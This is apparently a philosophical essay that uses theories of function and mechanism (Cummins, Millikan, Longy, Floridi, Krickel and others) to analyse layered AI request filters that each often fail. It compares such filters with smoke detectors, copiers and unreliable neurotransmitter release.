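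A better reply is to describe the capacity more fully, since people also want the system to answer ordinary requests. Suppose the target is to let through at most 4 percent of harmful requests and at least 95 percent of harmless ones. If A, B and C each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless requests, independently, about 97 percent of harmless requests get through. With the crashes, only 87 percent do, so the crashes prevent the system from having the capacity and have no function relative to it. The coin has no such function either, because if it replaces C, only 49 percent of harmless requests get through.

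This does not remove every accident. The limit on requests per user that a company sets only to save money may still slow attackers down without bothering many other people. In *Types of Mechanisms*, Krickel (2018) discusses a general version of this difficulty, "the problem of accidental goal contributions", and looks for a solution in regularity. A mechanism can be regular because it produces a certain result more often than any other result, or because that result comes from it more often than from any other mechanism. The server crash would fail both tests, since it mostly blocks harmless requests and the filters block most of the harmful requests that the system stops. But C, considered alone, might also fail the second test, because it stops four requests for every 80 that A stops. The test works better if A, B and C together form the mechanism.

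It seems right to say that the request limit has a protective function for anyone who wants to know what keeps harm down, because harm would rise if the company lifted it. Cummins accepts a similar conclusion about a stone that fell onto an old mosaic and happened to cast a shadow that told the time. Local people used it as a sundial for centuries, so that was its function, although nobody had put it there.

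The practical drawback is that a protective function of this kind gives nobody a reason to expect the protection to last. If computing becomes cheaper, the company may drop the limit without considering safety. Anyone who wants to know what the company was trying to do has to look at the limit's history, which Cummins's theory leaves out.

### Room for malfunction

The other main objection concerns parts that no longer work. Under Cummins's definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it. A smoke detector with a dead battery cannot detect smoke, so it seems to have no function and therefore cannot be failing to perform one.

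This account suits intermittent safeguards in one respect. C's function is to stop half of what reaches it, so it can miss requests regularly without malfunctioning. But if C gets worse and begins to miss 70 percent of what reaches it, the system lets through 5.6 percent of harmful requests and no longer has the capacity to keep the figure to 4 percent. Strictly speaking, no part then has a function relative to that capacity, including A, which still works exactly as it did before. All three safeguards have functions again if the capacity to be explained is letting through at most 5.6 percent. C does not count as malfunctioning under either description, even though it has become less effective.

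Cummins illustrated the problem with a safety device that is intended to prevent accidents but cannot do so. He allowed that, given the designer's intention, one can properly say that its function is to prevent accidents. He set this usage aside because it plays no role in the kind of analysis that natural scientists give. Davies went further and denied that natural traits can malfunction at all. On his view, people call a part defective because they have seen similar parts work and expect this one to do the same. Ron Amundson and George Lauder separated what a part is from what it does, arguing that biologists can recognise a malformed heart as a heart from its anatomy and ancestry. An engineer could likewise recognise a broken filter as a filter from its code and its place in the system, but this would not show that it ought to be stopping anything.

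Kroes (2001), in *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, argued that this loses something essential to technology. It makes sense to call a car good or bad, but not an oxygen molecule. To show why functions differ from ordinary dispositions, Kroes borrowed a test for solubility from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. If something is in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves.

Kroes then tried the same test on a copying machine, and it failed in both directions. Under the test, something installed and operated according to its instructions is a copying machine if and only if it produces copies. But a government office may produce copies of documents as a by-product of its work without being a copying machine. And a copying machine with a paper jam is still a copying machine, just a malfunctioning one, whereas sugar that failed to dissolve would not be malfunctioning sugar.

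The first half of this criticism is stronger against the bare idea that functions are dispositions than against Cummins's full definition, under which making copies gives the office a function only if someone can use it to explain a capacity of a larger system. The second half is harder to answer. A component can fail once and still have a statistical capacity, since one miss hardly shows that C cannot stop half of the requests. But probability cannot explain why a jammed copier is still a copier, because it fails every time until somebody clears the paper.

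A more recent defence of Cummins's definition does address the jam. It starts from the observation that "can" is incomplete until one specifies the conditions. A doctor may say without contradiction that a failing heart cannot pump efficiently and that it can, meaning that it cannot unaided but can with medication. Similarly, the dead smoke detector cannot sound an alarm when there is smoke, but it can when there is smoke and somebody has replaced the battery.

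The defence compares the capacities of the working detector and the dead one. Both produce an alarm when there is smoke and a charged battery, but the working detector already has the battery and the dead one still needs it. Because the full list of conditions is the same, a single analysis covers both detectors. It shows how smoke leads to an alarm, how the alarm leads to people leaving the house, and where the chain has broken. On this view, a part is dysfunctional if it can make its usual contribution to the system only if extra conditions are met. A brick is not a dysfunctional smoke detector, because no battery would make it respond to smoke.

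This is a good answer to the claim that Cummins's definition makes malfunction impossible. It also suits layered safeguards, since we naturally describe B as a backup for when A fails to do its job, which assumes that A can have a job and fail to do it. But it weakens the connection between having a function and giving protection, because the dead detector keeps its function without protecting the people in the house.

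The defence also needs limits on which extra conditions count. Without them, almost any program would count as a broken filter, because it would stop harmful requests if somebody rewrote it as a filter. Supporters of the defence also need a way to decide which conditions are normal. They can base this on how such parts usually perform, what the designer intended, natural selection or what users expect, and the choice can settle whether a safeguard is defective. Judged by its designers' intentions, a C that stops half of the requests that reach it is faulty if they designed it to stop 80 percent, but not if they designed it to stop half.

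Kroes doubted that there is always a clear line between a thing that malfunctions and a thing that has no function. If a mechanic takes a working car apart piece by piece, there is no obvious moment when it stops being a car. The same is true of a filter that misses a slightly larger share of requests each month. Its miss probability indicates how much protection is left, but not when the filter stops being a safeguard.

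## Function as what a thing was selected or designed to do

On Cummins's theory, a company's limit on requests per user can have the function of slowing attackers down even if the company set it only to save money. Many philosophers would call that a lucky side effect, because they hold that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Such theories are called etiological, from the Greek word for cause.

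### The effect that explains why a thing is there

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the view its modern form in 1973, and much of the later work, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, refined Wright's idea. As Krohs (2023), in *Function*, sets it out, Wright's definition has two conditions. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- X is there because it does Z; and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

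Vertebrates have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also thud, but no animal has a heart because of the thud, so thudding is not the heart's function.

The first condition is puzzling when applied to a single heart, which had to exist before it could pump anything. Karen Neander solved this by distinguishing the type of organ from its instances. Natural selection favoured hearts as a type because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the function of every heart, including one that cannot pump.

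Ruth Millikan relied on lines of descent instead. In the rough definition given in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989), an item can have F as a "proper function" in two ways. The first is that the item is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did. The second is that the item was produced by something whose own proper function is to bring F about, and which normally does so by making items like this one. The second way covers inventions. On Millikan's view, an inventor's intentions have proper functions too, so the first can opener could get its function from the inventor's purpose of opening cans.

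Neither condition requires the item to be able to do F now. Millikan thinks this is correct, since purposes are not always fulfilled. A defective can opener may be unable to open cans, but opening cans is still its function.

Millikan accepts an odd consequence of defining function by history. If scattered molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump as well as the original's, but pumping would not be its function, because the heart is not a copy of anything. Millikan compares such a heart to fool's gold. In the real world, anything as complex as a heart has the right history, so its present abilities are good evidence of a function, just as red litmus paper is good evidence of acid.

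Identical pieces of software can plausibly have different histories. Two companies might write the same ten lines of code to limit requests per user, one to save money and the other to slow attackers. The two limits slow attackers equally, but only the second has protection as its function.

Millikan also separates the function *of* a thing from what it functions *as*. A rock can function as a paperweight even though holding down paper is not its function, and both limits function as safeguards. This distinction seems the right way to settle the disagreement with Cummins. We need to know what the limit functions as to find out how many attacks get through today, and why it is there to predict whether the company will keep it.

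That reason can change. Krohs describes a broader theory by Justin Garson, who wanted to explain how a single connection between nerve cells can have its own function. The developing brain forms many connections and keeps the useful ones, so Garson counts an activity as a function if it led to the thing being kept or copied. If the first company later scraps its other cost-saving limits but keeps this one because it slows attackers, the limit gains a protective function.

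Krohs describes another version, by Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which only recent selection counts, so a thing may lose its function. A filter against a trick that no longer works on any AI system would lose its function once people stopped keeping it to block that trick. On Millikan's theory, the filter would keep its function but fail to perform it.

### Sperm and blind eyes

Longy reports two standard examples of things that keep their function even when they often fail to perform it. Millikan points out that sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, although hardly any of them do. Neander argues that the function of eyes would still be to see if a pandemic blinded 75 percent of people.

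The cases show that a thing can have a function at which it rarely succeeds. So C can still have the function of stopping harmful requests even though it misses half of those that reach it, and it could even if it missed 99 percent. But the cases give no reason to expect success, or to think that occasional success is enough for safety.

The failures in the two cases also differ. A sperm that never reaches an egg may be healthy, and most sperm have always failed to reach one. The blind eyes are diseased, and eyes in earlier generations mostly worked. A filter that stops 25 percent of harmful requests could resemble either case. Its makers may never have expected it to stop more, or it may have stopped 90 percent until something went wrong.

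Sperm also have an easier task than safeguards in one respect, because conception takes only one success among millions of attempts and the failures do little harm. A safety system may have to succeed on nearly every demand, since one miss can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Even a thousand safeguards in a row, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping a request, would let through about 37 percent of harmful requests.

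A thing can be selected for a function it performs badly, because it only has to do better than the available alternatives. If a company tries three filters that stop 1, 2 and 5 percent of harmful requests, it may keep the third because it stops the most. That filter has then been selected for stopping harmful requests, even though it lets 95 percent of them through.

### Designers, buyers and a filter for show

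Etiologists need something other than natural selection to explain why a filter is there. The explanation may be selection by users. Buyers abandon products that do badly and manufacturers copy those that do well, so the surviving products exist partly because their predecessors did the job. But people say what an artefact is for as soon as somebody makes it, before any buyer has chosen it. According to Longy, etiologists who considered this problem answered that a new artefact's function is whatever its makers thought it was for.

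Longy objects that this makes functions subjective. Suppose Boris builds a component and installs it where liquid passes through it and light falls on it. Its function is to cool the liquid or to reflect the light, depending on which he thought it was for, even though the component would be observably the same either way. Selection by users also depends on what people think, but historians and sociologists can study what people bought, kept and threw away.

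Defining function by intentions alone also makes functions too easy to acquire. Suppose an engineer makes a lucky charm and tapes it to a server, sincerely believing that it will stop harmful requests. If the maker's belief is enough, the charm has the same function as C. This definition doesn't help anyone tell whether a safeguard is more than wishful thinking.

A filter that a company installs for show is a harder case. Suppose the company wants to tell customers that it filters requests, but does not care whether the filter works and has never seen it stop anything. If the company's own staff wrote the filter just to reassure customers, then reassurance is its function whether we judge by intention or by selection, because that is both why they made it and why the company keeps it.

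If the company bought a standard filter instead, its function depends on whether we are explaining why the product exists or why this company installed it. The product exists because earlier copies stopped harmful requests for other customers, so this copy inherits the function of stopping them. But the company installed it because it looks good. Wright's phrase "is there" could refer to either fact. It seems best to say that the program is for stopping harmful requests, even though its installation here is for show. A safety assessor should worry about the installation, because a company that wants only the appearance of a filter has little reason to connect it properly or keep it up to date.

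A filter bought to stop harmful requests has that function even if it has never stopped one. It may have missed a thousand harmful requests, or it may never have received any, like a sprinkler in a building that has never caught fire. The difference matters to an assessor deciding how much to trust the filter, but the filter's function is the same in both cases.

### Longy's theory

Longy proposed a single theory for organs and artefacts that does not let a maker's belief create a function by itself. In slightly simplified form, an item X has the function of doing F if, as an item of its type, it has an objective property O such that:

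- O implies that X has probability P of doing F in certain circumstances; and
- X is there because of O.

For a heart, O is roughly the property of belonging to a species in which selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. For a new artefact, O may be the property of having been built to a specification that, by the laws of physics and chemistry, gives it probability P of doing F. This link between specification and result held before anyone built the first example, so a designer could discover it and build the artefact because of it. An artefact can therefore have a function even if nothing of its kind has worked before.

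The lucky charm does not qualify, because it has no chance of stopping a request. The in-house filter has no protective function either, even if it would stop a few requests, because it is there for show.

Longy's theory only partly deals with the case of Boris, because it limits how his private thoughts can affect his component's function without making them irrelevant. He cannot give the component the function of cooling if nothing built that way could cool. But if it can both cool and reflect, his reason for installing it still determines which ability explains its presence.

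Longy concluded from the sperm case that a function cannot require a high probability of success. Each function therefore has its own P, with no minimum. A value of 0.5 or even 0.01 would be enough for C.

The words "as an item of its type" explain how a broken item can have a function, and why a broken copier is still a copier. A physicist who examines a dud light bulb can usually tell that it won't light, but someone buying a bulb wants to know how likely an item sold as a bulb is to have a structure that will light. If 99.5 percent do, the dud has a P of 0.995 as a member of its type.

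Longy argues that this probability is a real feature of how people make things. Engineers might aim to keep defective items below 0.5 percent, and compare the cost of expensive materials with the cost of cheap ones plus a device that removes 98 percent of defective parts. If one in ten cheap parts were defective, about 0.2 percent of the remaining parts would be. Competition also affects how many defective items a manufacturer can afford to sell. By contrast, nobody should expect the share of defective items among yellow hairdryers made in Singapore in May 1999 to be important, because no common process accounts for that particular group.

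Bigelow and Pargetter's earlier propensity theory, defended in *Functions* (1987), bases a thing's function on what it tends to bring about. Longy describes a function in this theory as a capacity that improves its owner's chances of survival. Bigelow and Pargetter use probability to describe how much the capacity helps, whereas Longy uses it to describe whether the item has the capacity at all. The propensity theory also depends on future effects, so a new trait can have a function the first time it appears.

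To apply the propensity theory to safeguards, one has to replace survival with an outcome such as preventing harm. The limit set to save money would then have a protective function as soon as it began to slow attackers down, and so would a working filter that a company had bought for show. Defining function this way is useful for predicting harm. But if a function is a capacity, a safeguard that loses the capacity seems to lose the function too, so the theory, like Cummins's, has trouble with broken things.

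### A thousand copies of one filter

Longy's P is easiest to understand for a product that either works or does not, such as a bulb. C is different because all copies of the program are identical, and each one misses half of the harmful requests it receives.

Suppose a shop sells 1,000 smoke detectors, of which half work perfectly and half are dead, while a software company sells 1,000 copies of C. Assume that C has a fixed gap, so that every copy misses the same requests. A randomly chosen detector has a 0.5 chance of responding to a fire, and a randomly chosen copy of C has a 0.5 chance of stopping a random harmful request. But the two products protect their buyers in different ways:

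| | Smoke detectors | Copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who get some protection | Half | All |
| Buyers who get complete protection | Half | None |
| Could swapping the item for another help? | Yes, if it is dead | No |
| Chance that two items together miss a demand | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Applying Longy's definition to C requires deciding what counts as doing F. If F is stopping at least half of harmful requests, every copy of C does it and P is 1. If F is stopping a single harmful request, P is 0.5, but P is then a success rate per request rather than the share of copies that work. Longy's examples include both kinds of probability. For bulbs, P is the share of good ones, while for sperm it has to include the failures of healthy sperm, which are most of the failures. The argument from factories and competition supports treating P as the share of working items better than it supports treating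 P as a success rate, because C's success rate also depends on which requests people send.

It would be clearer to use two numbers, the share of items that work and how often a working item succeeds. Both are needed for software because identical copies can be installed differently. If 10 percent of customers connect C wrongly, so that no requests reach it, and C stops half of the harmful requests it receives, the chance that a random customer's filter stops a random harmful request is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Better instructions would raise the share of filters that work, and a better program would raise how often those filters succeed.

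### Expected failure and malfunction

If C's makers promised only that it would stop half of all harmful requests, a single miss is no sign that anything is wrong with it. The definition in *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) explains why. An artefact "dysfunctions" if it is less reliable or effective than people can justifiably expect of that type of thing. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if it hits as often as other guns of the same type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is dysfunctional, even if it starts the car more often than not, because normal starter motors do better.

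Under this definition, an artefact's capacity matters more than its result on any one occasion. An anti-aircraft missile can miss its target while functioning properly, and a missile designed for slow aircraft is not dysfunctional if it cannot hit a modern jet. Likewise, a filter sold only for English text does not malfunction when it misses a harmful request in Welsh, although the harm may be just as great.

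Floridi and colleagues also give a looser description, on which an artefact dysfunctions if it sometimes fails to do what it is supposed to do. Taken literally, this would make every miss by every safeguard a dysfunction. Comparing an artefact's performance with justified expectations is better, because it distinguishes a filter that has become worse from one that was never very good.

It can take many observations to tell a faulty installation from a sound one. Suppose a customer suspects that an installation of C now misses 70 percent of harmful requests instead of 50 percent. If the installation is sound and its misses are independent, it will still miss at least seven out of ten harmful requests about 17 percent of the time, so seven misses in ten is weak evidence of a fault. It will miss at least 70 out of 100 in only about one in 25,000 such tests.

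The expectation must also come from a sensible comparison. Floridi and colleagues point out that nobody should call a broken dart gun sound just because it works as well as other broken dart guns. Similarly, a software company could avoid selling a dysfunctional filter by promising almost nothing. Bad design is a further complication. If a type of ballpoint pen writes poorly on most paper, each pen is as good as its type allows, so none of them dysfunctions, but people would hesitate to say the pens work properly.

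Whether a safeguard is malfunctioning is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it gives. A filter that should stop 99 percent of harmful requests but stops only 90 percent is malfunctioning, yet it gives more protection than safeguard C, which can let through half of them while working exactly as specified.

Floridi and colleagues use the word "misfunction" for a different problem, in which an artefact does its job but has an unwanted side effect that was avoidable. A camera that takes good pictures but overheats is misfunctioning. So is an oven that cooks well but scorches the floor, because other ovens do not. They do not say the same of an ordinary petrol car that pollutes, as long as no comparable alternative avoids the pollution.

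A filter's false alarms, such as C blocking a chemistry student's homework question, could be misfunctions in this sense, depending on how other filters perform. If a similar filter could stop as many harmful requests with fewer false alarms, C's design is at fault. If every comparable filter has to block some harmless requests to stop half of the harmful ones, the false alarms are more like a side effect, as the car's exhaust fumes are.

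### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction. Since all copies of a program contain the same instructions, no copy can do worse than the others unless the hardware is at fault. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them, every copy will add them correctly. The mistake is in the design, and the designer is responsible.

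They treat a well-known bug in the same way. An update to the game EVE Online used the same name for a file as one the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers would not start. In their view, no individual copy was at fault, because the error was in the program's design and every copy had it. At most, they argue, a type of software can misfunction by comparison with a similar type that avoids the side effect, and even this comes down to errors in design or specification.

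If Floridi and colleagues are right, C's software never malfunctions when it misses a request, whatever its makers promised. This conflicts with Millikan's claim that members of any functional category can be defective. Suppose an update makes every copy of C miss 70 percent of harmful requests. Millikan could say that all the copies are defective because they are bad at what led people to copy the earlier versions. Floridi and colleagues could reply that the updated program is a new type of software, which does exactly what its new design makes it do.

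The reply is consistent, but customers who relied on C would have good reason to call the update a failure. The disagreement is partly about how broadly to use the word "malfunction". Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, had already argued that malfunction, in the usual philosophical sense, is only one of several ways a computation can go wrong.

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, say that the argument rests on the false assumptions that software engineers completely control what a machine does and that software is a self-contained unit. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and processes are involved in making and running it. Its performance can therefore get worse without any hardware failure or design error.

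This objection seems especially strong for filters that learn from examples. Engineers choose the examples and the training method, but they do not write a rule for each request, and the filter may respond to some requests in ways nobody chose or foresaw. Calling every resulting miss a design error uses the word "design" very loosely.

Floridi and colleagues are still right on the practical point that a manufacturer can repair or replace one faulty oven but has to recall the whole model if the design is bad. If C misses a request because of a gap that every copy shares, reinstalling C will not help, and every other customer has the same problem.

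Often, though, a failure has more than one cause. A filter might miss a request after its makers updated the program, a customer changed a setting, and users began to phrase their requests differently. Any one of these changes alone would have been harmless. De Haas and Houkes conclude that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed, or who could have anticipated it.

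## Being part of a mechanism that often fails

Even if C's function is to stop harmful requests, it may seem too unreliable to be part of the mechanism that stops them. Philosophers of science have debated a very similar doubt since the early 2000s, mostly using examples from biology.

### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers now accept. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. If the phenomenon to be explained is the greenhouse effect, the parts include the sun, the Earth and the gases in the atmosphere. Their activities include giving off and absorbing radiation, and their organisation includes the atmosphere's position around the Earth.

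A machine or other system also has to be operating to count as a mechanism. A dead smoke detector is therefore part of the house but not part of any mechanism that detects smoke.

Krickel similarly treats a mechanism as a sequence of causes rather than a piece of equipment. On a strict reading, C would then be part of the mechanism for some requests and not for others. A and B stop 92 out of 100 harmful requests before they reach C, so C is involved in only the other eight. C plays no role in most instances, so if it belongs to the mechanism in general, that must be because of its role in this type of process.

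The minimal definition does not specify how often a mechanism must work, but an influential earlier one did. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver required mechanisms to be regular, meaning that they work in the same way "always or for the most part" under the same conditions.

This requirement was meant to support general explanations. Scientists want to know what generally happens when nerve cells fire. Krickel's *Types of Mechanisms* contrasts such cases with the events that led to the death of the French critic Roland Barthes, which may have formed a one-time mechanism and so cannot explain anything general. Safety engineers also need general explanations. A power cut that happens to interrupt an attack explains why that attack failed but gives no reason to expect the next one to fail.

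C does not obviously meet the requirement. It stops half of the harmful requests that reach it, and half is not "for the most part".

### Nerve cells that usually fail to pass on a signal

The standard counterexample is neurotransmitter release. A neurotransmitter is the chemical a nerve cell uses to signal to another cell. An electrical impulse travels to the end of the nerve cell and opens channels that let in calcium. The calcium makes small sacs called vesicles fuse with the cell's outer membrane and empty their neurotransmitter into the gap between the two cells. Bogen pointed out that this process usually fails, and Krickel calls such processes high-failure mechanisms.

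*Synapse Geometry and Receptor Dynamics Modulate Synaptic Strength* gives a release probability of about 0.2 for one type of cell in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, so about four impulses in five release nothing. The probability also varies a lot between release sites. *Characterization of developmental and molecular factors underlying release heterogeneity at Drosophila synapses* reports values from 0.01 to about 0.5 among some 300 sites where a single nerve cell meets a single muscle in fruit fly larvae.

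Yet muscles respond to nerves very dependably. *The Active and Periactive Zone Organization and the Functional Properties* (Cano and Tabares, 2016) describes the neuromuscular junction, where a nerve meets a muscle, as a giant and highly reliable synapse. *Microphysiological Modeling of the Structure and Function of Neuromuscular Transmitter Release Sites* (Laghaei and Meriney, 2022) gives figures showing how unreliable the junction's parts are. An active zone is a site where vesicles wait at the membrane, ready to fuse.

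| | Frog | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Active zones in one junction | About 600 | About 700 |
| Vesicles ready to fuse | 12,000 to 24,000 | About 1,400 |
| Vesicles released by one impulse | About 415 | About 160 |
| Chance that a given zone releases one | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Chance that a given vesicle fuses | 0.022 | 0.11 |

In the frog, the rate per vesicle is low because release takes two successive unlikely steps. A calcium channel has about a 20 percent chance of opening during an impulse, and the calcium that flows through an open channel has about a 5 percent chance of making a nearby vesicle fuse. Multiplying the two gives about 1 percent, which is about half the observed rate but the right order of magnitude.

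The junction is reliable because it has so many vesicles. Suppose that each of the mouse's 1,400 vesicles fuses independently, and that an average of 160 do so per impulse. The number would then fall below 120 on fewer than one impulse in a thousand. Laghaei and Meriney report that the usual release is more than the muscle needs to contract, a surplus physiologists call the safety factor. If the muscle needed 80 vesicles, half the usual number, fewer than one impulse in a billion would release too few. Having many vesicles would help much less if something, such as a shortage of calcium, made every vesicle less likely to fuse.

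This is a biological case similar to von Neumann's bundles of unreliable lines. Its parts combine differently from those in A, B and C, because the muscle needs many successes at once, whereas only one safeguard has to catch a harmful request to stop it.

Whether release "fails more often than it succeeds" depends on the unit counted. In the frog, a single vesicle almost always fails, an active zone succeeds two times in three, and the whole junction hardly ever fails. Bogen's point holds for single vesicles and for many synapses in the brain, but not for the junction. Similarly, safeguard C fails half the time, but the system that contains it does not.

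Low rates may even help the junction as a whole. Laghaei and Meriney explain that using only a few vesicles per impulse is thought to keep the nerve from running out of them during repeated signals. Some safeguards have low success rates for a comparable reason. A company might send human reviewers only one conversation in ten so that they have time to read each one carefully. The reviewers will miss at least 90 percent of harmful conversations, but they might miss even more if they had to rush through every conversation.

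### Giving up regularity, or loosening it

Scientists accept the calcium story as the explanation of neurotransmitter release, so a rule that excludes it is flawed. Bogen (2005), in *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations*, concluded that mechanisms need not be regular at all. On this view, a mechanism can produce an effect without producing it regularly. Bogen (2007), in *Causally productive activities*, developed the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that we understand causation through particular activities such as pulling, scraping and burning. Blocking a request seems to be such an activity. If C blocks one request, it has caused something, whether or not it blocks the next.

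This account works well for explaining what happened on a particular occasion. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to install C, since a filter that only ever blocked one request would have been just as much a cause on that occasion. Bogen describes scientific uses for generalisations other than explanation, so an engineer could agree with Bogen about what causes are and still need C's success rate to predict anything.

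Andersen (2011), in *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, kept the requirement of regularity but broadened it. Without some regularity, Andersen argues, we could not pick out a mechanism from all the other causal processes around it, or use it to support general explanations. Andersen, in *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities*, adds that mechanisms are an alternative to laws of nature, not to regularities. As Krickel reports the view, a mechanism that usually fails is still regular if it meets either of two conditions:

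- it succeeds in a consistent percentage of cases, which may be low; or
- whenever it fails, we can identify something that interfered.

C could meet either condition, depending on how it fails. If it has a fresh 50 percent chance on every request, its success rate is steady. If it has off periods, the interference is whatever turned it off. A fixed gap is harder to classify, because C's success rate is then steady only as long as people keep sending the same mix of requests, and an attacker who finds the gap can reduce that rate to zero. It also doesn't seem right to say that the wording of a request interfered with C, since C's function is to read requests.

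Andersen also distinguishes several places where a mechanism can be regular or irregular, including how reliably an input starts it, how stable the connections between its parts are, and how reliably it produces the final result. This distinction is useful for assessing monitors. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm for 90 percent of harmful requests, every alarm reaches a reviewer, and the reviewer acts on 30 percent of them. The system stops only 27 percent of harmful requests, but the monitor and its connection to the reviewer are both fairly regular, and most of the failures occur at the reviewer.

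Krickel objects to both of Andersen's conditions. Scientists accepted the explanation of neurotransmitter release without knowing what interferes when release fails. If the process is truly random, perhaps nothing interferes. Success rates may also be inconsistent. They differ between sites in the fruit fly figures, and Krickel cites evidence that they also change over time at a single site. Branco, Staras and colleagues (2008), in *Local dendritic activity sets release probability at hippocampal synapses*, also note that release probability varies across synapses.

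Krickel adds that a success rate of 0 percent is perfectly consistent, so Andersen needs a minimum above zero, and any minimum would be arbitrary. This last objection seems too quick, because "more than zero" is less arbitrary than "more than 50 percent". A process that never produces an effect is not a cause of it, while one that occasionally does can be. Krickel's better question about low rates is why a mechanism that produces a certain result 5 percent of the time explains that result rather than whatever happens the other 95 percent of the time.

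Lane DesAutels (2011), in *Against Regular and Irregular Characterizations of Mechanisms*, argues for a stochastic definition, in which a mechanism produces its results with certain probabilities. DesAutels argues that too few processes would count as mechanisms if they had to be fully regular, but that knowing about a mechanism would not help us predict or change anything if regularity played no part in the definition.

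DesAutels (2014), in *Mechanism and Chance*, treats these probabilities as propensities, which depend on the ways a mechanism might work and how likely each one is. The three safeguards can deal with a harmful request in four ways. A stops it with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.12 and C with probability 0.04, and it gets through with probability 0.04. DesAutels holds that propensities help to explain results without causing them. This makes sense for C, whose 0.5 probability of stopping a request that reaches it doesn't itself stop any request, but helps to explain why four requests in a hundred get through rather than eight.

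DesAutels's position suits intermittent safeguards best of the three, because it includes the success rate in the description of the mechanism. But the idea of a stochastic mechanism does not by itself answer Krickel's question about low rates.

### Krickel's comparative definitions

Krickel compares a mechanism with its rivals instead of setting a minimum success rate. Krickel rejects, for example, the rule that a mechanism has to succeed in more than 50 percent of cases. This rule would exclude C by the smallest possible margin. It would also accept a filter that stopped 501 of 1,000 harmful requests but reject one that stopped 500, although no user could tell the two apart.

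An old example about disease suggests looking at how often an effect has a particular cause, rather than how often the cause produces the effect. Most people with syphilis never develop paresis, a severe brain disease, but everyone with paresis has had untreated syphilis. Syphilis therefore explains paresis, even though it rarely leads to it.

Krickel calls the relationship reverse regularity if every instance of the phenomenon comes from the mechanism. That is too strict for most cases. Dizziness can come from low blood pressure, a disorder of the inner ear, medicines or alcohol, and even neurotransmitter release could result from a lightning strike. Krickel therefore makes both directions comparative. If M is a type of mechanism and P is a type of phenomenon:

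- the sequence of M and P is comparatively regular if and only if more instances of M cause or constitute an instance of P than cause or constitute an instance of any other type, P*; and
- the sequence is comparatively reversely regular if and only if instances of M cause or constitute more instances of P than do instances of any other type, M*.

M explains P if and only if the sequence meets at least one of these conditions. (A mechanism constitutes a phenomenon when its activity makes up the phenomenon instead of coming before it.)

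The reasoning is that a comparatively regular mechanism M would explain no other phenomenon better than it explains P, while if M is comparatively reversely regular, no other mechanism would explain P better than M does. Cancer meets only the second condition. Damage to a cell's DNA usually does not lead to cancer in the ordinary sense, and when it doesn't, the typical result is what researchers call occult cancer. But no other type of mechanism produces cancer more often.

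### Why C seems to fail both tests

Suppose we treat each safeguard as a mechanism, with stopping a harmful request as the phenomenon and letting one through as the alternative result. Out of 100 harmful requests:

| Safeguard | Stopped | Let through | Comparatively regular? | Share of all 96 stops | Comparatively reversely regular? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | Yes | 83% | Yes |
| B | 12 | 8 | Yes | 13% | No |
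| C | 4 | 4 | No | 4% | No |

C fails the first test because of a tie, and the second because A stops far more requests. Using these tests to decide which safeguards are working parts would exclude C, even though removing it would double the harm.

The result of the second test also depends on the order of the safeguards. If C comes first, followed by A and then B, C stops 50 requests, A stops 40 and B stops six. C now passes because it stops more requests than either of the others, although four requests still get through and C contributes no more than before. The test therefore does not measure how much protection each safeguard provides.

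C could still fail Krickel's first test even if we don't count a miss as something C brings about, on the grounds that the sender causes the harm and C only fails to prevent it. This is because C also blocks some harmless requests. Suppose there are 9,900 harmless requests for every 100 harmful ones, and each safeguard wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless requests that reach it. C would then block about 97 harmless requests and only four harmful ones, so by Krickel's test it would explain blocked harmless requests better than blocked attacks. Even A would fail, because it would block 99 harmless requests and 80 harmful ones.

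Krickel has two good replies. One is that the definitions are about explanation, not about which things are parts of a mechanism. They say when a type of mechanism explains a type of phenomenon, and the natural candidate here is the whole series of safeguards. Taken together, A, B and C stop 96 harmful requests and let through four, and nothing else in the system stops more. C is part of that series and doesn't have to pass by itself, just as a single calcium channel doesn't have to explain neurotransmitter release by itself. (False alarms are still a difficulty, since the three together block about 294 harmless requests. Krickel would have to count blocking a harmless request and blocking a harmful one as the same type of result, or limit the explanation to harmful requests.)

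The other reply is that one phenomenon can have several mechanisms. Insects have compound eyes and people have a different kind, and both mechanisms explain vision. Krickel suggests that such cases usually involve different contexts. C's own context is the requests that A and B have missed. C makes all the stops in that context, so it is comparatively reversely regular there.

This reply must limit what counts as a context, since almost any safeguard would pass in a narrow enough one. The system's layout determines which requests reach C, so C's context is not arbitrary. But Krickel accepts that how we sort mechanisms and phenomena into types depends partly on our interests, so under these definitions we cannot settle every case by counting.

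The first reply is more convincing, but it leaves the original question open. Even if the whole series explains why harm is low, we still need a way to tell which things in the series are working parts. A lucky charm taped to the server is in the system too, so being in the system is not enough to make something a working part.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

Some parts of a mechanism don't help it work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes separating these from the relevant components as a central problem for theories of mechanism. In 2007, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability, under which a part is a component if one can change what the whole mechanism does by changing what the part does, and vice versa.

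When neuroscientists damage a rat's hippocampus, the rat gets worse at finding its way through a maze. When they put a healthy rat in a maze, its hippocampus becomes more active. Together, these results suggest that the hippocampus is part of the mechanism rats use to find their way.

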